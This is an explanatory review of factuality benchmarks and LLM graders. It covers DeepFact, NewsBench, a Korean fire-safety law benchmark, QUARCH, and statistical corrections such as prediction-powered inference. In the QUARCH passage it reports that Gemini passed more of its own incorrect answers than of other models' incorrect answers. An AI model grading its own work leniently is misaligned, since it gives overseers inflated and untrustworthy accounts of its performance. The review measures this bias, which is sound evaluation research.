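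An expert who reads a confident, well-sourced argument may accept it uncritically. Huang and colleagues tracked this in the first audit. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Expert's first label | Agent's verdict | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

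The experts got 115 of the 143 right. They would have got 104 right by always adopting the agent's verdict, so they were not just deferring to it. In the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong, they switched to the agent's verdict 4 times. They did not know how accurate the agent was, and the instructions warned them that both its verdicts and their own contained errors.

Other people are more easily misled. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged difficult claims. Those who read an explanation by ChatGPT were 74% accurate, about the same as those who read Wikipedia passages (73%), and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 54% on the same claims for workers who read the passages and 49% for workers with no help.

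People seem to judge an AI's answer better when they also see an argument against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people an AI's answers to science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Adding an explanation that defended the answer raised the share of right answers people accepted from 61% to 75%, but also the share of wrong answers, from about 53% to 58%. With arguments both for and against, people accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experts in DeepFact were in a similar position to the group that saw both sides, since they could compare the agent's reasoning with the reasoning behind their own label.

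The evidence on deference covers only the first audit, which used the weakest agent. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, but they may be more convincing. The experts also returned to the same claims in every round. No comparison group rechecked its labels without an agent, so rechecking alone may account for part of the improvement.

The last row of the table shows a more basic limitation. The audit corrected none of the 16 cases in which the expert and the agent were both wrong. An expert reviews a label only when a model's output contradicts it, so an error shared by the expert and the agent stays in the benchmark until a different model's output contradicts the label.

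### Grading an agent on labels it helped to revise

DeepFact-Eval, the agent that Huang and colleagues built, reads the whole report to find out what a claim means in context. It then writes several search queries, summarizes the documents it finds, and goes back to each document with questions about details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

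Judged against the final labels, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 was correct on 83.4% of the claims. SAFE, which judges claims from Google search results, was correct on 55.9%, which gives the 27.5-point lead the paper reports. A grader that labelled every claim "supported" would have scored about 60%, higher than SAFE. The scoring put SAFE at a disadvantage, because SAFE splits a sentence into small claims and the researchers counted the sentence as unsupported if SAFE rejected any of them. As a result, SAFE passed only 41% of the supported sentences. GPT-Researcher, an agent built for writing research reports, is a fairer comparison. It scored 69.1%, accepting 99% of the supported sentences but also a large majority of the unsupported ones.

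Another problem with the comparison is that DeepFact-Eval was used to challenge the labels in the second and third rounds, but SAFE was not. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, show how much a model's suggestions can shift human labels toward its own. They asked crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of unaided workers, and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Identifying themes is more subjective than checking facts, and Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might be harder to sway.

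Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the agents that challenge it. They plan to keep monitoring the hidden claims, whose answers no agent can change, and to bring the experts back whenever agents have changed more than 5% of the labels. They say they left out SAFE and the other rivals because none beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. They also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if an expert and a second agent both agreed. This raised accuracy slightly in the second round but lowered it slightly in the third.

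The best evidence that the agent's lead is real comes from three older benchmarks whose labels it did not help create. On SciFact, which tests claims against the abstracts of scientific papers, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. The researchers examined the 29 disagreements and found 12 in which the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported. The abstract says only that common variants of the gene showed no convincing link, and it mentions a rare variant that may raise the risk.

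ExpertQA is a more direct test of expert labels, because specialists wrote its questions and judged the answers. Huang and colleagues took 200 sentences that those specialists had labelled definitely correct or definitely incorrect, and DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of the labels. Fourteen of the 90 sentences made no checkable claim. New experts judged 30 of the others without seeing the original labels or the agent's verdicts, and their judgements matched the agent's on 28. They were allowed to use language models, which may have biased them towards the agent's verdicts, but some of the original labels were plainly wrong. For example, one specialist had marked as correct the statement that an in-memory database does not save data to disk, although many do.

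*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports a similar audit in medicine, with two precautions that DeepFact lacks. A model reviewed each label five times and flagged it only if at least four reviews found a clinically significant error. The study then used the revised labels to test models released after the audit, rather than the model that had reviewed the labels.

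### NewsBench: experts who disagree about "true"

DeepFact had one specialist per claim, so it could not measure whether specialists agree. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *NewsBench*, for chatbots' answers to questions about politics and current events. Their company, Forum AI, hired senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals to set the standards and settle disputes. Specialists with fact-checking experience then judged individual claims. They could label a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and had to label everything else true, including ambiguous claims.

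Agreement on the test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39. The experts agreed much better on what type of source an answer cited (0.83) and whether it was politically neutral (0.72), even though neutrality sounds like a more subjective question. They judged neutrality with a detailed flowchart, while the standard for claims left them to decide how strict to be. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and two experts can read the same evidence but disagree about whether it covers most states.

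The experts also agreed more often than an alpha of 0.39 suggests. A fifth of the test claims were false, and if each expert labelled about that share false, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to agreement on roughly 80% of all the claims. A senior expert still had to decide the label for each claim on which they differed.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes the same difficulty in older fact-checking benchmarks. When five of its authors rechecked labels that a model had flagged as suspect, they at first agreed with one another only 52.4% of the time. They then moved the ambiguous claims into a separate dataset instead of forcing a label on them.

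The NewsBench judge is an agent that uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web. On about 300 test claims, its macro-F1 was 0.69 and its accuracy was 74%. Labelling every claim true would have given a higher accuracy, 80%, but a lower macro-F1, 0.44. The published averages imply that the judge identified about 46 of the 60 false claims and wrongly labelled about 64 of the 240 true ones false. More than half of its "false" verdicts were therefore wrong by the experts' labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that VeriScore also tends to reject too much.

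Wilde and colleagues argue that the labels are partly to blame. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. Including the claims that the experts had also called false, Wilde and colleagues conclude that about 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible.

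The 60% combines cases where the judge was right with ambiguous cases, even though ambiguous claims should count as true under NewsBench's own rule. The review also left out false claims that the judge had accepted, so it could only make the judge look better.

The 85% does not describe the test set either. The test set would supply only about 64 disputed flags, so most of the 200 reviewed must have come from elsewhere. If the 60% also holds for those 64, about 84 of the test set's 110 flags are defensible, or 77%.

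Claims in the test set were also much harder than usual. When Wilde and colleagues used the judge to grade four chatbots on about 3,000 questions, it labelled between 0.85% (GPT-5.5) and 4.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) of a chatbot's claims false. These rates would have been far higher if the judge had labelled a quarter of all true claims false. The judge is therefore probably more than 74% accurate on ordinary claims, but the test does not show how much more.

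### What a label costs

Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography in 2023, which works out at 10 to 15 cents a claim, compared with the $7.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid for JSFactCheckBench. The table adds DeepFact, with its cost estimated from 400 hours of work at about $30 an hour.

| Dataset | Who judged the claims | Verdicts per claim | Time per claim | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
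| FActScore | Freelance fact-checkers | Usually one | Under 40 seconds | $0.10–0.15 |
| JSFactCheckBench | Professional annotators | Three | 9 minutes | $7.50 |
| DeepFact | Doctoral students and researchers | One, open to revision | 25 minutes | About $13 |

The FActScore time is estimated from its annotators' hourly pay. They could work quickly because all the claims in a biography were about one person and the evidence was in Wikipedia, often on a single page. In JSFactCheckBench, each annotator spent about three minutes searching several web pages and copying the passage that decided the claim. A single verdict cost $2.50, so repeated annotation explains only a factor of three in the price difference.

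Finding evidence is usually the slowest part of labelling. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that one annotator needed more than four hours for a text of about 400 words, most of it spent collecting evidence. Audits take less time than first verdicts because the model has already done some of the searching. In DeepFact, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the three audits together took the rest. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 if it checks ten related claims at once, which lowers its accuracy to 76.3%.

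### Choosing the annotator

Crowd workers can judge short public claims reasonably well when researchers combine several people's answers. In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), a crowd's combined verdicts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (an alpha of 0.79). Si and colleagues found that a single crowd worker who has just read a model's explanation is much less reliable.

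Non-experts can also decide whether a given passage supports a claim. The three annotators for JSFactCheckBench came from a commercial annotation company, and many of the questions were about medicine or nuclear energy. Two other people relabelled 50 of the claims using the passages the annotators had chosen, and all the labels agreed for 94% of those claims. This agreement is little evidence of whether the annotators had found the best passage.

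A professional fact-checker is a better choice when someone still has to find the evidence or trace a claim to its original source. The disagreements in NewsBench suggest that fact-checkers also need a written rule about strictness. For example, whoever designs the benchmark has to decide whether a claim that "all restrictions" ended fails if one remains, or fact-checkers will decide differently.

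Subject specialists are worth paying for when a claim is about the state of a field. One report in DeepFact called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. A fact-checker could easily find papers that call it promising, but the specialist marked the claim inconclusive because recent reviews had not shown reinforcement learning to be better than the alternatives.

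Specialists are less dependable on small details. Huang and colleagues chose doctoral students partly because more senior researchers had often paid less attention to detail in pilot tests, and even the students missed many of the planted errors. A person without a doctorate can spot two swapped citations by opening both papers. A fact-checker or a model could check the citations and figures first, leaving the specialist more time for the claims that need expertise.

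## A legal benchmark: what grader errors do to a model's score

A grader that agrees with people on almost nine answers in ten can still get a model's score wrong by ten points. One example is a benchmark of questions about South Korean fire-safety law, where two people rechecked the grader's verdicts.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that people sent to the country's National Fire Agency. Agency officers answered each one and cited the relevant law, so their replies serve as gold answers. The answers can be hard to find because an act often leaves the details to a decree or a technical standard. One question is whether an open-air corridor counts towards a floor's area when deciding if the floor is "windowless", a status that brings requirements such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test but takes its definition of floor area from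 a decree on buildings.

GPT-4o graded the models' answers against the official ones. It was instructed to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive", and 0 otherwise, with no explanation. Two of the researchers then graded GPT-4o's own answers by hand.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
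| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The automatic grader agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers (a kappa of 0.74). But GPT-4o scored 72.0% when people graded its answers and 62.1% when the automatic grader did, because the automatic grader wrongly failed twelve answers for each one it wrongly passed.

### Working back to the true score

Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, here 61.2/72.0, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 27.1/28.0, or 0.968. The score that the grader reports is then

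observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

This is the same straight line that explained why FActScore can rank models correctly while getting their scores wrong. Solving it for the true score gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For GPT-4o, this is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818, or 72%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when the grader is a language model.

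Recovering 72% here only confirms the arithmetic, because both error rates come from the same answers. The formula is more useful for answers that nobody has checked. In the main experiment, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the relevant legal texts and 24.5% without any, according to the grader. If the grader's error rates were the same in that experiment, the true scores were about 68% and 26%, so the texts raised the score by about 42 points instead of 34.5.

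The correction is larger for the higher score because a better model gives more correct answers that a strict grader can wrongly fail. Lee and colleagues show that a grader's raw score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low for models above it. For the fire-safety grader, this threshold is 18%.

The corrected score is also less certain than the raw one. Let *o* be the observed score, *t* the corrected score, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. If the grader marks *n* new answers, and people have labelled *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

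[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Grading more answers by machine shrinks only the first term. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance, so a poor grader makes the corrected score very uncertain.

### Strict graders and lenient ones

Chae and colleagues found that the automatic grader mostly marked correct answers wrong when the official reply was short and the model gave more detail. One question was whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could go without fire detectors. The agency replied that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places with outside airflow, such as barns, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed that exemption along with seven others. Human graders accepted this answer, but the automatic grader rejected it.

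Other graders are too lenient. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. The grader, a Brazilian language model called Sabiá-4, splits each official answer into separate requirements and decides which ones a reply meets. In the paper's example, a question about the role of ATP in muscle contraction has three requirements, and a reply that meets two gets two thirds of the marks.

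Two people checked 200 of these verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94.5%, and one agreed with Sabiá-4 on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Most of Sabiá-4's errors were unmet requirements that it counted as met. Differences in the graders' instructions may partly explain why Sabiá-4 was lenient and the Korean grader strict. A reply can seem to meet a narrow requirement just by mentioning the right term, whereas a grader checking whether an answer is "sufficiently comprehensive" can fail one that is otherwise correct.

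Santos and colleagues prefer a slightly lenient grader to a strict one for a benchmark meant to rank models. But if the error rates are the same for every model, a strict grader preserves the ranking just as well.

A grader's errors can also nearly cancel out. *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Eleven specialists graded 925 answers from ten models, and three language models graded the same answers.

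| Grader | Agreement with experts | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | – | – | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.4% | 47 | 51 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 67 | 43 | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 87.0% | 84 | 36 | 59.7% |

The three agreement figures differ by at most 2.4 points, but Claude's average score is almost exactly right, while Qwen's is 5 points too high. Gemini was also more lenient when grading its own answers, passing 8 of its 28 incorrect ones (29%), compared with 16% of all incorrect answers. Claude passed 3 of its own 45 incorrect answers (7%).

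Prakash and colleagues argue that Claude is a suitable grader because its 89.4% agreement is close to the 90.9% agreement between two experts. This comparison favours Claude because the 90.9% measures agreement between individual experts, while the 89.4% measures Claude's agreement with the experts' final verdict. A third expert settled the 84 disputes, each time agreeing with one of the first two. On average, each of the first two experts therefore differed from the final verdict on 42 answers (4.5%), while Claude differed on 98 (10.6%). The experts had a small advantage here because their votes helped decide the verdict.

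Even human-level agreement would not show that a grader's scores are accurate. Half of the 54 language models Han and colleagues tested reached that level, but their test does not measure whether a grader makes more mistakes in one direction than the other.

Claude's grading errors balanced out only because the ten models' average accuracy happened to be close to 52%. That is about the accuracy at which a grader with Claude's sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.89) produces a correct raw score. At the same rates, a model that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and one that is right 20% of the time would score 27%.

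### Error rates that differ between models

All these corrections assume that the grader has the same error rates for every model. Suppose a second model answers the fire-safety questions as accurately as GPT-4o, at 72%, but words its answers more like the agency's replies, so the grader passes 95% of its correct answers instead of 85%. The grader still passes 3.2% of incorrect answers. The second model's observed score is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.032, or about 69%, which is seven points higher than GPT-4o's even though the two models are equally accurate.

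Correcting both scores with GPT-4o's error rates makes this worse. GPT-4o's score rises to 72%, which is correct, but the second model's rises to 81%. Dividing by 0.818 restores real gaps between models that the grader shrank, but it also enlarges false ones. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each model.

Similarly, graders on Natural Questions accepted more false answers from one version of InstructGPT than from another, which reversed the ranking of the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. These questions are multiple-choice, so the models' true accuracy was known. The grader, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the right answer. It passed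 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Raw score from the grader | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 57.5% | 57.7% |

Gemma was 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader scored it 13 points lower. Correcting both scores with Qwen's error rates widened this false gap to 33 points. Using Gemma's own rates for its score removed the false gap but gave a 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy that ran from 0% to 100%. On Gemma's answers, the grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, compared with 1 expected by chance. The case shows that the correction formula cannot produce a useful estimate from a poor grader's scores, though graders that can see a gold answer are usually much better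 than this one.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method avoids estimating the two error rates. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the grader marks all of a model's answers and experts label a random sample. The difference between the experts and the grader on the sample corrects the overall score. If a verdict of "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the formula is

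estimate = grader's average over the full set + average of (expert's verdict − grader's verdict) over the sample

Suppose the grader marks 2,000 of a model's answers and passes 64% of them. Experts and the grader then both mark another 200 of the model's answers, chosen at random. Both pass 122 and both fail 54. The experts pass 22 that the grader fails and fail 2 that the grader passes. On these 200, the experts' score is (22 − 2)/200, or 10 percentage points, higher than the grader's. Adding 10 points to the grader's 64% gives an estimate of 74% for the model's score.

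The experts' grades alone would give a score of 72%. But the grader passed 62% of the sample and 64% of the full set, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than average, and the formula adjusts for this.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader influences the result:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on the full set − grader's average on the sample)

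Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula. PPI++ instead chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.63 in this example. If the grader is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the experts' labels. The table compares the methods on this example, with margins for a 95% interval.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 64% | ± 2.1 |
| Experts alone | 72% | ± 6.2 |
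| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 74% | ± 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 74% | ± 5.1 |
| PPI++ | 73% | ± 4.3 |

The grader's own score has the narrowest interval, but that interval includes only the sampling error from using 2,000 answers, not the grader's bias. PPI++ has twice that margin but accounts for the bias. To match the precision of PPI++ without a grader, the experts would have to label about 410 answers instead of 200.

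The older correction is no more precise here than the experts alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the older correction to improve on the human labels alone. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to help, however many answers the grader marks.

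The older correction, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, is better when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled sample and the answers that need scoring. For example, GPT-4o scored 24.5% on the fire-safety questions without legal texts. Adding the 10-point difference from the human check would raise this to 34%, while the older correction gives 26%. If the error rates stayed the same, 26% is right, because a strict grader wrongly rejects few answers when few are correct. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample from the same model under the same conditions.

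In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only correction that ranked the two models correctly, but it put Gemma's lead at about 14 points when the actual lead was 5. It did better in mathematics, where the models were practically tied. The raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and PPI++ reduced the gap to 0.7 points, with an interval that included a tie.

Other researchers have begun applying these methods to language models used as graders. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026) compares the two approaches, and according to Fiedler its results favour PPI++ on precision. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to rankings where researchers use the votes so far to choose which two models people compare next. Most earlier versions require researchers to choose the sample without looking at the results.

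### What a correction leaves wrong

A corrected average does not show which verdicts were wrong. In the example with 200 labelled answers, the grader misjudged 24, so it probably made about 240 more mistakes on the 2,000 answers that only it marked. All of these mistakes remain a problem for a developer who uses individual verdicts to train a model or find its weak subjects.

The methods also assume that the human labels are correct, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If the experts in the example had wrongly passed 10 of the 200 answers, the average of their labels and the prediction-powered estimate would both be 5 points too high, and the interval would not reflect this error. The specialists in DeepFact missed many of the planted errors, so mistakes on this scale are plausible.

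The two people who checked the fire-safety answers were not legal experts. Chae and colleagues say expertise was not necessary because the checkers had the official answers and the relevant laws, and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.88). But both checkers could still have been too lenient in the same way. When asked about the open-air ramp, GPT-4o presented its whole list of exemptions, including bathrooms and foundries, as places on such a ramp that need no detectors. The checkers accepted the answer because it was useful and contained the right exemption, but a fire officer might well have failed it, as the grader did. If the grader was right to fail half of the answers that the checkers thought it had failed by mistake, GPT-4o's true score was about 67%, and the corrected score of 72% would be 5 points too high.
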